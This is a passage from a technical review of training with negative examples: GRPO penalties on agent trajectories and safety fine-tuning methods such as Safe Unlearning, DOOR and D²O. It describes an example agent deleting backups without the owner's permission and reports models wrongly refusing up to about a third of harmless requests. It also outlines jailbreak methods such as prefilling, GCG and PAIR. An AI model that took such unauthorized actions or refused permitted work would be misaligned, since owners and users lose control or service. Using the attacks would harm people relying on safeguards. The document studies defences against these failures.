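Penalizing an agent's failures can make it lose a skill that it used correctly in many of them. A search agent that gives a wrong answer may have searched for the right thing and then misread the results. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so it penalizes the sensible search along with the mistake. In the μ-GRPO experiments, the damage came from penalizing text after an unlikely token. Here, the risk comes from penalizing the steps before the mistake, which often appear in successful responses too.

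### One harmful action after four harmless steps

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. It checks disk usage, finds the largest folder, opens it and lists the old backups inside. It then either asks the owner before deleting anything, which is safe, or deletes the backups without asking, which is harmful. The safe and harmful trajectories share the first four of their five steps.

We can treat each step as a single choice with its own logits, as in the earlier softmax example. The agent takes each shared step with probability 0.80 and the one alternative with probability 0.20. At the fifth step, it deletes the backups with probability 0.50, asks with probability 0.40 and does something else with probability 0.10. The table shows the effect of penalizing the harmful trajectory either at every step or only at the deletion, with the update weight and step size both set to 1.

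| Probability | Before | Whole trajectory, 1 update | Deletion only, 1 update | Whole trajectory, 5 updates | Deletion only, 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared step | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Asking, once at step five | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Complete safe trajectory | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.000003 | 0.41 |
| Complete harmful trajectory | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | below 0.00000001 | 0.0002 |

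After one update, the penalty on the whole trajectory cuts the probability of the harmful trajectory to 0.08, compared with 0.12 under the other penalty. The extra reduction comes entirely from the agent reaching the fifth step less often. Once it reaches that step, it is equally likely to delete the backups under either penalty. After five updates with the whole-trajectory penalty, the agent almost never completes the task in any way, and a developer who measured only harmful actions would count this as a success.

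The pushes on the shared steps would cancel if the same update also included the safe trajectory with an equal and opposite advantage. Advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so on fresh samples any step that all the responses share word for word gets no net push. An archive of incidents usually has no matching successes, so nothing cancels. The pushes also cancel only partly when good and bad trajectories take the same steps in different words.

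Applying this to harmful actions is an inference from the softmax calculation. The experiments on GRPO below penalized wrong answers.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that GRPO often fails to make correct responses more likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, after the similar effect in preference training. It occurs for a correct response y⁺ if

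log π_after(y⁺ | x) < log π_before(y⁺ | x) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. The definition covers correct responses that become less likely and also those that barely gain, although the loss is supposed to reinforce them.

To isolate the effect of penalties, the researchers had three small models answer each math question eight times and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log probability of the correct answers. They repeated this with the negative advantages set to zero, so that the model trained only on its successes.

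With full GRPO, many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share became less likely. Training only on successes usually raised their likelihood much more, often several times more on the questions where GRPO had done worst. The failures on those questions were typically nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format.

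However, removing the penalties altogether did not improve accuracy. After a full training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 41.1% with GRPO and 39.8% with training on successes only. Some correct answers also gained less on this model without the penalties.

### Sparing the tokens that resemble a success

Deng and colleagues therefore keep the failures but weaken the penalty on selected tokens. For each token k′ in a failed response, they estimate how much penalizing it would hurt the correct responses to the same question:

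s(k′) = Σₖ α(k, k′) · (hₖ · hₖ′)

The sum runs over all tokens k in the correct responses. As in the CHES score, h is a hidden embedding. Unlike CHES, this score keeps the coefficient for each pair of tokens:

α(k, k′) = (eₖ − πₖ) · (eₖ′ − πₖ′)

Here π lists the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at that position, and e is a list with 1 for the token written and 0 for the rest. Their difference is the model's prediction error. The coefficient is large if the same token appears at both positions and the model gave it a low probability each time.

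The method, called NTHR, compares each score with a threshold based on how strongly the correct responses support one another. Tokens above the threshold get a reduced penalty or none. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A failed response lists the primes correctly but omits 29 from its list of odd numbers, so its answer is eight instead of nine. Many of its high-scoring tokens are part of correct reasoning, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

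In the single-update test, sparing these tokens raised the probability of correct answers much more than sparing the same number of random tokens. Over full training runs, it improved accuracy modestly, by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came almost entirely from solving five more problems on one competition test and one more on another, while scores on two larger tests fell.

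A follow-up, *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), also measured the influence of tokens in correct responses. A small share of tokens had most of the influence, and training on those alone gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. Penalizing some tokens in failed responses also made correct answers more likely. This helps explain why discarding failures can hurt, and why it matters which parts of them training penalizes.

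### How search agents collapsed

In single-answer mathematics, lazy displacement only slowed learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) studied agents that use a search engine, where lazy displacement was much more damaging.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, to answer factual questions. The model had at most three turns during training, and at each turn it could reason, send a query to a search tool that returned three Wikipedia passages, or give its final answer. It wrote five responses to each question, and each response's reward depended only on its final answer. The loss skipped the retrieved passages because the model had not written them, but they remained in the context for everything it wrote next.

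With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps. The researchers divide the decline into three phases:

| Phase | Probability of correct responses | Reward | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stagnation | Almost constant | Rising | Stable |
| Steady decay, about steps 60 to 120 | Falling slowly | Still rising | Stable |
| Acceleration, after about step 120 | Falling sharply | Starts to fall, then collapses | Growing rapidly, then exploding |

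The reward gave no warning of the collapse during the first 120 steps. The entropy of the model's predictions rose slowly, then surged before the collapse. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer responses or extra searches can't explain the surge.

The researchers repeated the single-update test at different points in training. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

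The shared step in these trajectories was usually the first search. Deng and colleagues counted the first action of a failed response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful response. By training step 140, about 60% of failed responses had a correct first action. The model was thus getting better at searching, but a growing share of the penalties fell on good searches. The probability of the first action started out higher than that of the second, dropped below it around step 110 and then collapsed.

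One pair of responses answered a question about who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final. Both made similar plans, searched for the winner in slightly different words and retrieved the same passages. One correctly answered "North Queensland Cowboys". The other answered "North Queensland" and received a penalty on its entire response.

### Unlikely failures and similar failures

The paper extends the theorem behind NTHR to responses with several turns. A correct action gains probability more slowly, and may lose it, as the following quantity grows:

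w⁻ · Σ α⁻ (h⁺ · h⁻) − w⁺ · Σ α⁺ (h⁺ · h⁺′)

The first sum compares the tokens of the correct action with every token in the failures, and the second with every token in the successes. w⁻ and w⁺ are the sizes of the GRPO advantages for failures and successes.

Penalizing failures does more damage when the model already assigns them low probability, because their prediction errors, and therefore the coefficients α⁻, tend to be larger. These larger errors reflect the factor 1 − p in the softmax calculation.

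Penalizing a failure also does more damage if its hidden embeddings resemble those of successes, since h⁺ · h⁻ is then large. So a penalty on one wording of a good search also lowers the likelihood of another wording of the same search.

Agents are prone to both conditions. Retrieved passages differ from what the model would write, and in tests on 50 questions the model assigned its own text a lower probability after each additional round of search. Similar failures are common because many begin with a good search.

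Deng and colleagues argue that the two conditions reinforce each other in a "death spiral". Penalties on failures make similar successes less likely, so the model becomes less confident and writes more responses to which it assigns low probability. Those responses receive stronger penalties, which lower its confidence further. Late in training, one response to a question about the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham* began with a long stretch of meaningless words. GRPO penalized every word, and because the response was long and unlikely, it contributed many large terms to the sum.

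The evidence for this spiral comes from measurements during training and from the effect of the remedy. The theorem does not prove that the spiral occurs, because it leaves out clipping and, like the earlier theorem on DPO, covers only the direction of change at one instant.

The paper also describes PPO as comparatively stable in this setting, but PPO doesn't reliably prevent collapse. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) reports a PPO run on a search task in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stopped making valid tool calls around steps 250 to 300. Gradients then exploded and the success rate collapsed. Li and colleagues blame unreliable advantage estimates and highly variable probability ratios for single tokens, and their remedy includes averaging the ratio over each turn. Lazy displacement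 is therefore unlikely to be the only way search agents collapse.

### Protecting the successes

The remedy for GRPO, called LLDS, leaves the penalties on failures as they are and adds a cost for making good responses less likely. For each token in a response with a zero or positive advantage, let

Δ = log π_old − log π

be the fall in its log probability since the previous version of the model. For each action, such as a search query with its reasoning, the added loss is

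Σ max(0, Δ) if Σ Δ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The total is averaged over tokens and multiplied by a coefficient λ, usually 0.2. Suppose an action has two tokens, and the log probability of one falls by 0.3 while that of the other rises by 0.1. The action as a whole has become less likely, so the loss is 0.3. If the second token had risen by 0.4, the loss would be zero.

On the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training collapsed around step 200 without the added loss and around step 220 with λ = 0.01, but did not collapse with λ = 0.2. This is the best evidence that falling probabilities help cause the collapse, because the researchers changed them directly. It isn't conclusive, since LLDS also limits how far the model can move at each update, and another way of limiting updates might also have prevented the collapse.

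The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from earlier work and are for the best checkpoint before each collapse, so part of the improvement may come from being able to train for longer.

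The 3-billion-parameter base model gained least because it kept searching only once per question, even when training was stable. Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection on the final-answer tokens to discourage the model from answering too early. It began to search more than twice per question, and its score rose to 44.0%. The paper's headline figure for this model, a relative gain of 45.2%, appears to use a baseline trained on less data. Relative to the 31.2% baseline in the table, the gain is 41%.

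A developer could use the same idea in safety training by protecting the probability of harmless, successful trajectories while penalizing harmful ones. This would require harmless, successful trajectories that resemble the harmful ones, and these experiments did not test the approach.

### Penalizing only the faulty step

Other researchers change which steps are penalized. *R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model review its own attempt, find the turn where it first went wrong and try again from there. The original and the retry share everything before that turn, so training updates the model only on what follows this shared part.

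Masking the turns that good and bad attempts share made little difference. Without the mask, the average reward of a small Qwen model fell from 0.928 to 0.914 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 0.663 to 0.649 on an online shopping task. Of the three components that the researchers removed in turn, the mask mattered least. Removing the extra weight on successes instead lowered the ALFWorld reward to 0.881. The mask's small effect is plausible because the shared turns are identical, so the updates from good and bad attempts largely cancel out. Any remaining update would probably favour the successes, since they carry triple weight.

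*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. After each attempt, the agent lists its errors, assigning each to a category and quoting the step where it occurred. The software discards any report whose quotation doesn't match that step. A regression on task outcomes then estimates how much each category harms performance, and the method divides a limited penalty among the steps the agent cited.

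A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way succeeded on 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. An earlier design that spread a penalty over every step reached 77.6%. The two runs also differed in the size of the penalty and in how they combined scores, and the earlier one had a technical failure, so where the penalty was applied may explain only part of the gap.

The advantage also depended on the length of the task. Compared with a method that started from the same model but did not use the agent's diagnoses, the new method scored 10.4 points higher on ALFWorld, which allows 30 steps, and 5.0 points higher on a shopping task, which allows 15. It scored 2.7 points lower on search tasks with at most four steps. An early mistake is easier to find from the outcome alone when the trajectory is short.

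Locating the error was difficult. Another language model read 300 failed attempts and marked the step in each whose correction would most likely have made the attempt succeed. The step with the largest penalty matched the marked step in only 82 attempts, compared with 21 for the comparison method.

The design could be useful for safety because it can penalize a bad step in a successful attempt, which matters if an agent completes its task by doing something harmful. It also provides a signal when every attempt at a task has the same outcome, whereas GRPO's advantages would all be zero. But its penalties are based on task success, so it wouldn't penalize a harmful shortcut that helps the agent succeed. A safety developer would have to set penalties for such shortcuts separately.

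### Step-level penalties in agent safety

At least one safety study, *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has applied penalties to single steps. It trained search agents not to split a harmful request into innocent-looking queries and combine the results. It generated many possible attack trajectories and used another model to score the risk of each action.

Each successful attack yielded a DPO training pair, consisting of the earliest action above a risk threshold and a safer alternative written by the original model. Both actions follow the same history, which serves only as context, so the loss does not directly penalize the steps before the risky one. The training data also included pairs for later risky actions and for the final answer.

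| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | Correct answers to ordinary questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1% → 18.0% | 28.4% → 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% → 14.6% | 30.1% → 34.1% |

Running DPO only on the final answers prevented fewer harmful responses. Ordinary training on the safer alternatives led to low rates of harm but made the agent worse at answering questions. The improvement on ordinary questions doesn't prove that step-level penalties preserve abilities, because 8,000 of the roughly 10,000 training questions were ordinary ones. The researchers also didn't test a penalty on whole trajectories, so the comparison in the server example is still untested for harmful actions.

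Other safety methods score whole trajectories. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that is given every tool call but combines its verdict into one reward. *RUBAS* (2026) rates complete trajectories on helpfulness and on the safety of tool use, arguments and responses. It reports better safety with little loss of function, so whole-trajectory scores don't necessarily damage an agent. It also trains on new responses, where penalties on shared steps may cancel.

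A developer can also turn a failure into an example of what to do. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) uses agents' failed trajectories to supervise repairs, and reports 82.6% less compliance with harmful requests than strong baselines. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trains the agent on a safe action at the point where it would otherwise go wrong, and leaves already safe behaviour unchanged. In the server example, this would mean training the agent to ask the owner after it lists the backups.

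These step-level methods depend on finding the right step to penalize. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to check each tool call and identify unsafe ones, which could supply the labels. That model was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones before a further round of training to balance its errors. Labels with this bias would again penalize harmless steps. Some harmful trajectories also have no single unsafe step, since each query in a split-up request may be harmless by itself.

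## Negative losses on harmful answers in safety fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly tested penalties for harmful behaviour on single answers, where they don't have to decide which step to penalize. They fine-tune a chat model with answers to dangerous requests as negative examples, then measure its safety and general ability. Nearly all of these experiments also train the model on good answers, such as refusals, so a low rate of harmful responses doesn't prove that the penalty had an effect. The most useful comparison is with a model trained on the same good answers without the penalty.

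### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) made an early attempt to train with negative losses on harmful answers in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They argued for it mainly on cost, since users and testers can supply harmful answers cheaply, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually needs people to write good ones. They also argued that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful outputs, even if the model then produces nonsense.

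Their loss had three parts:

L = −ε₁ · L(harmful answers) + ε₂ · L(mismatched answers) + ε₃ · KL(normal prompts)

where L(·) is the prediction loss and the ε's are weights. The first term is gradient ascent. The second trains the model to answer a dangerous question with a random reply to some unrelated, harmless question. The third keeps the model's predictions on normal prompts close to the original model's.

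The harmful answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses to dangerous prompts outside the training data.

| Model | Before training | Ascent and KL term | Ascent, mismatch and KL terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

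The models mostly replied to dangerous prompts with blank space or meaningless strings, which Yao and colleagues considered the best possible result when a model has no good answers to learn from. They claim better alignment than RLHF at 2% of the computing time, but they count nonsense as an acceptable reply. They trained their supervised baseline on books, so the comparison doesn't show what training on good answers alone would have achieved.

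The loss was also an unreliable measure of progress in the training runs. After about 200 batches of plain ascent on OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave abusive replies. Based on the softmax calculation, this is probably because making one recorded answer very unlikely can leave other harmful answers likely. After about 1,000 batches the abuse had stopped, but the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

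Yao and colleagues found that the normal data should have the same format as the harmful data. Otherwise the model can learn to respond to the format of a prompt and ignore its content. Ordinary chat looks quite different from agent trajectories, so a developer who penalizes harmful trajectories would probably need to include harmless ones in the normal data.

They also expected large models to have enough capacity to tolerate gradient ascent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives a reason to doubt this, since a language model spreads its knowledge over many parameters and uses the same ones in many contexts. Later evidence supports the doubt. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried gradient ascent on harmful answers, and accuracy dropped substantially on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They advise against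 using gradient ascent for safety training.

### A bounded penalty added to refusals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, a different group from the inventors of NPO, combined an NPO-type penalty with ordinary training. Their method, Safe Unlearning, uses the loss

L = α · log(1 + r^β) + γ · L(refusals) + L(harmless conversations)

where r is the probability ratio of the harmful answer, and α and γ are weights. Apart from a constant factor, the first term is the NPO loss.

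The small training set had 100 dangerous requests from the HarmBench benchmark, each with a refusal written by GPT-4o and a harmful answer written by an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. It also had 1,000 harmless conversations. It contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but the tests included many.

The table gives success rates for attacks using 100 other HarmBench requests. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. The last column covers 250 harmless requests from XSTest, worded to resemble dangerous ones.

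| Model and training | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | Prefilling | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 87% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 88% | 67.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with refusals and penalty | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 67.4% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, harmless conversations only | 67% | 74.2% | 92% | 59.7% | 2.8% |
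| Mistral 7B, with refusals | 34% | 27.3% | 85% | 59.4% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with refusals and penalty | 1% | 1.7% | 0% | 58.9% | 7.2% |

The second and third rows for each model use the same refusals and conversations, so the penalty probably caused the difference. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the largest, adding the penalty cut the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 22.9% to 0.2%, and MMLU stayed at 78.9%.

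Removing the other terms did more damage. Without the refusals, both main models answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense. Without the harmless conversations, Llama's score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of ten, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. Its MMLU score dropped only from 67.4% to 66.3%, so multiple-choice scores again reflected little of the damage.

### A stronger refusal baseline

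Safe Unlearning's advantage may depend on how the comparison model was trained to refuse. The comparison model's training refusals always came at the start of a reply, so it was not trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, a weakness that prefilling attacks exploit.

Zhao and colleagues gave their models that practice. Their method, DOOR, minimizes

L = −log π(safe answer | prompt, first k tokens of a harmful answer) + (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

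with k chosen at random for each example. The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening, and the second is the NPO loss on the harmful answer. With β = 0.5, the penalty's update weights at the four standard ratios are 1, 0.48, 0.18 and 0.02. The refusal keeps a constant weight of 1, unlike the preferred response in DPO, whose weight falls as the gap between the two responses widens.

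The training data contained 400 dangerous prompts and 400 harmless instructions. The total loss weighted DOOR at 0.2 and ordinary training on the harmless instructions at 0.8. The next table shows attack success rates. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for prompts that make a model comply, and multi-turn attacks approach a harmful request gradually over a conversation.

| Model and training | Multi-turn | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | HellaSwag accuracy |
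|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 52.1% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals after harmful openings | 51.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 52.1% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.4% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, refusals after harmful openings | 50.5% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 51.3% |
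| Gemma 2 2B, DPO | 44.6% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, DOOR | 52.5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 50.4% |

Better refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against prefilling, and the penalty added only 1.6 points on Llama and 0.1 on Gemma. The penalty helped more against GCG, adding five points on both models, or about 20 of HarmBench's 400 requests. It made no clear difference on multi-turn attacks, where it prevented about two successful attacks out of 94 on Llama and allowed about two more out of roughly 100 on Gemma.

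Better positive examples might therefore produce much of the large gain seen in the Safe Unlearning experiments. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different models, attacks and settings, and neither compared Safe Unlearning's penalty with training on refusals that follow a harmful opening.

DPO's results suggest that a weak positive signal makes safety fine-tuning less effective. After a harmful opening, the DPO models gave safe words an even lower probability than the original models did. This is likelihood displacement again, this time with pairs that contrast a clearly safe answer with a clearly harmful one. DPO was closer to NPO alone than to refusal training in its resistance to prefilling.

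A further improvement came from changing the positive half of the loss. The weighted version, W-DOOR, gives each refusal token the weight

(π*(token) / π_ref(token))^(1/τ)

where π* is a DPO-trained model, π_ref is the reference model and τ is 5. This emphasizes words such as "cannot", at which a reply turns from compliance to refusal. It reduced prefilling success on Llama from 5.5% to 3.4% and multi-turn success on Gemma from 52.5% to 34.7%.

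### How far the penalty spreads

A penalty on 100 harmful answers can't cover every dangerous request, so it has to affect related answers too. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect. They measured it by the perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) of harmful answers to unseen requests. On Llama, Safe Unlearning raised this perplexity from 1.71 to about 589,000.

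Random guessing over Llama's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 128,000, so the model assigned these answers a lower probability than random guessing would, even though the loss was bounded. A bound on the loss doesn't stop the probability from falling, especially when penalties on similar answers also lower it.

Gradient ascent that went this far below chance destroyed the model's usefulness in unlearning experiments, but here MMLU fell by less than half a point. One plausible reason is that harmful answers have less in common with the text the model should keep than the unlearning targets did. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's internal representations of harmful and harmless answers formed separate clusters, whereas TOFU's questions and answers about forgotten authors are very similar to those about retained authors.

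The effect also depended on context. Before training, Llama began its answer to a request about sabotaging a laboratory with "Here" 23% of the time. Safe Unlearning reduced this to about two in a hundred billion. For a question about business etiquette, the probability of the same opening barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.8%.

The models mostly kept their knowledge of topics close to the harmful material. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics, such as how cash machines prevent fraud. Llama still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. But on XSTest, Llama refused almost 30% of harmless requests, compared with 4.4% after refusal training alone. The damage was greatest on harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, as the analysis of a single negative update predicts.

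Results for DPO on the same data show how a longer push can increase both safety and unnecessary refusals:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity of unseen harmful answers | Handwritten jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, large β | 2.2 | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 855,000 | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 589,000 | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 1,760,000 | 3.9% | 5.2% |

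DPO with the smaller β lowered the probability of the harmful answers much further. Circuit Breaker, which changes the model's internal representations of harmful answers until they are at right angles to the originals, is an exception to the pattern. It caused few unnecessary refusals despite an even higher perplexity, but it often answered dangerous requests with nonsense. If it did the same on some XSTest questions, counting refusals could miss the problem.

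The penalty hardly changed the XSTest refusal rate in the DOOR experiments, which rose from 39.6% to 40.7% on Llama and from 40.0% to 40.7% on Gemma. These figures are hard to interpret because the original models already refused more than 40% of requests. Zhao and colleagues also count 350 safe requests in XSTest, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 250, so the larger set may include requests that a model should refuse.

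The ripple effect was weakest when harmful answers had little in common. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 15% of the time on Llama and 26% on Mistral. Many of the successful attacks involved open-ended requests, such as a request for a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity. Two such articles can use entirely different arguments, whereas sets of bomb-making instructions share many steps.

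Zhang and colleagues also found gaps where harm was subtle, as with biased rankings of people, or depended on context and policy. Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on context and policy too. Deleting a folder is fine with the owner's permission but harmful without it, so a penalty on one unauthorized deletion may not generalize to the right cases.

### Using the model's own answers as the positive examples

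Developers don't always have good answers to pair with the harmful ones, and the preferred answers in safety datasets can be harmful themselves. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, therefore discarded the dataset's preferred answers and used ones that the model had generated. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), has the loss

L = −log σ( (β/K) · Σᵢ log ρᵢ − α · log ρ⁻ )

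Here ρ⁻ is the probability ratio of the harmful answer, and ρ₁ to ρ_K are the ratios of K answers generated by the model. The main experiments used K = 11 and α = β = 0.1. The loss is DPO with the single preferred response replaced by an average, which limits the influence of any one bad sample. Without the generated answers, it reduces to log(1 + r^α), the same form as NPO.

The table shows results for Alpaca 7B, an early chat model, trained on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, so the scores have no natural units.

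| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6% |
| Dataset's preferred answers only | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2% |
| Model's own answers only | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0% |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers only | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6% |
| Bounded penalty on harmful answers only | −0.91 | −13.49 | Not listed |
| DPO, model's own answers against harmful ones | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6% |
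| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7% |

Training on good and harmful answers together reduced harmfulness more than training on either alone, which is good evidence that the penalty contributed something. How much it contributed is uncertain, because the runs on good answers alone may have been poor baselines. Training on the model's own answers cut its MMLU score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike ordinary training, DPO and D²O compare the model with a reference model, which can limit this kind of drift.

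Duan and colleagues describe the gradient-ascent run as catastrophic unlearning, but its scores hardly differ from the original model's, so it looks more like the run changed the model too little. Its 20% win rate against the original, as judged by GPT-4, doesn't establish whether the model changed too much or too little, because many comparisons may have been ties.

To generate varied and fairly harmless answers, the researchers added instructions, including moral ones, to the prompts. Without these instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09. A developer who replaces human-written answers with the model's own therefore still has to find prompts that elicit good behaviour.

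Better positive examples mainly made the model more helpful. When GPT-4o selected higher-quality answers for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. The main experiments don't measure how often the models complied with dangerous requests or refused harmless ones, so some of D²O's loss of helpfulness on Alpaca could come from excessive refusals.

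### A penalty that grows again

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses PKU-SafeRLHF's separate labels for which answer is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. If only the more helpful answer is unsafe, the method swaps the preference so that the safe answer is preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It keeps pairs of safe answers, so training still penalizes some safe answers for being less helpful.

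For a pair with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, they define

R = (ρ⁻ / ρ⁺)^β · e^C

where C sets the strength of the safety penalty. For two safe answers, the last factor is 1. An earlier method, SafeDPO, turns out to be the special case with loss log(1 + R), whose update weight is proportional to R / (1 + R). The version that Nguyen and colleagues recommend has a weight proportional to

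(R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / s

where λ and s are settings. They chose it because it gives much more weight to pairs in which the unsafe answer is still too likely. The table compares the two weights for λ = 0.2 and s = 1.

| R | SafeDPO | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 252 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 6.3 |

BSO's weight reaches its minimum when R is about 0.28, then rises as the unsafe answer becomes even less likely. The loss on a single pair also has no lower bound. The paper's proof that training ends at the ideal safe model assumes probabilistic preferences, so each answer in a pair is sometimes preferred. If a dataset always rejects the same answer, it has no examples to offset the pressure to make that answer less likely.

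A large C may hide this in practice. The best value in the experiments was 30, which makes R about 10¹³ at the start of training, so the weight may still be falling for most of the run. The same starting value gives safe-unsafe pairs far more weight than pairs of safe answers, which could explain why the method was sensitive to its settings. Helpfulness and safety both dropped sharply when λ reached 0.6, and results also worsened when C was 40 or more.

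With well-chosen settings, BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and three other baselines on both helpfulness and safety, as measured by reward and cost models, on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The main experiments include no benchmark of general ability or test for unnecessary refusals. They also don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the safe answers paired with it.

### Labelling bad text instead of penalizing it

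Training can also use bad examples without any negative updates. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023) compared this approach with a penalty by training small models (124 million parameters) from scratch. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code.

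The penalty was unlikelihood training. For each token in a bad passage, with probability p, the loss is

−α · log(1 − p)

and the update weight works out as α · p / (1 − p). For a token that starts at a probability of 0.5, with α = 1, the weights at the four standard ratios are 1, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.00005. The loss is therefore bounded below. It also treats each token separately, so its weight doesn't vanish on long passages as NPO's can.

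The alternative, conditional training, puts a marker before each passage to label it as good or bad. The model trains on all the passages in the ordinary way, and developers put the good marker before the prompt when they use the model. A simpler baseline, filtering, discarded low-scoring documents and trained the model only on the rest.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and preserved the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. Unlikelihood training also cut toxicity significantly, and the resulting model was by far the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. But it became very poor at predicting last words, possibly because the penalty applied to every word of a toxic sentence, including ordinary ones. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

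On the other two tasks, unlikelihood training improved behaviour only slightly. It was the method least resistant to prompts that sought personal information, and it consistently scored lowest for writing working code. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text on all three tasks. The penalty thus had a clear advantage over training on good text alone only in resisting provocation to toxicity, and that advantage came with serious drawbacks.

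These models were tiny and trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for safety fine-tuning. Labelling also leaves the bad behaviour in the model, and someone who could insert the bad marker might bring it out. This is less of a concern for a company that controls the whole prompt than for one that publishes its model's weights.

### Whose harmful answers

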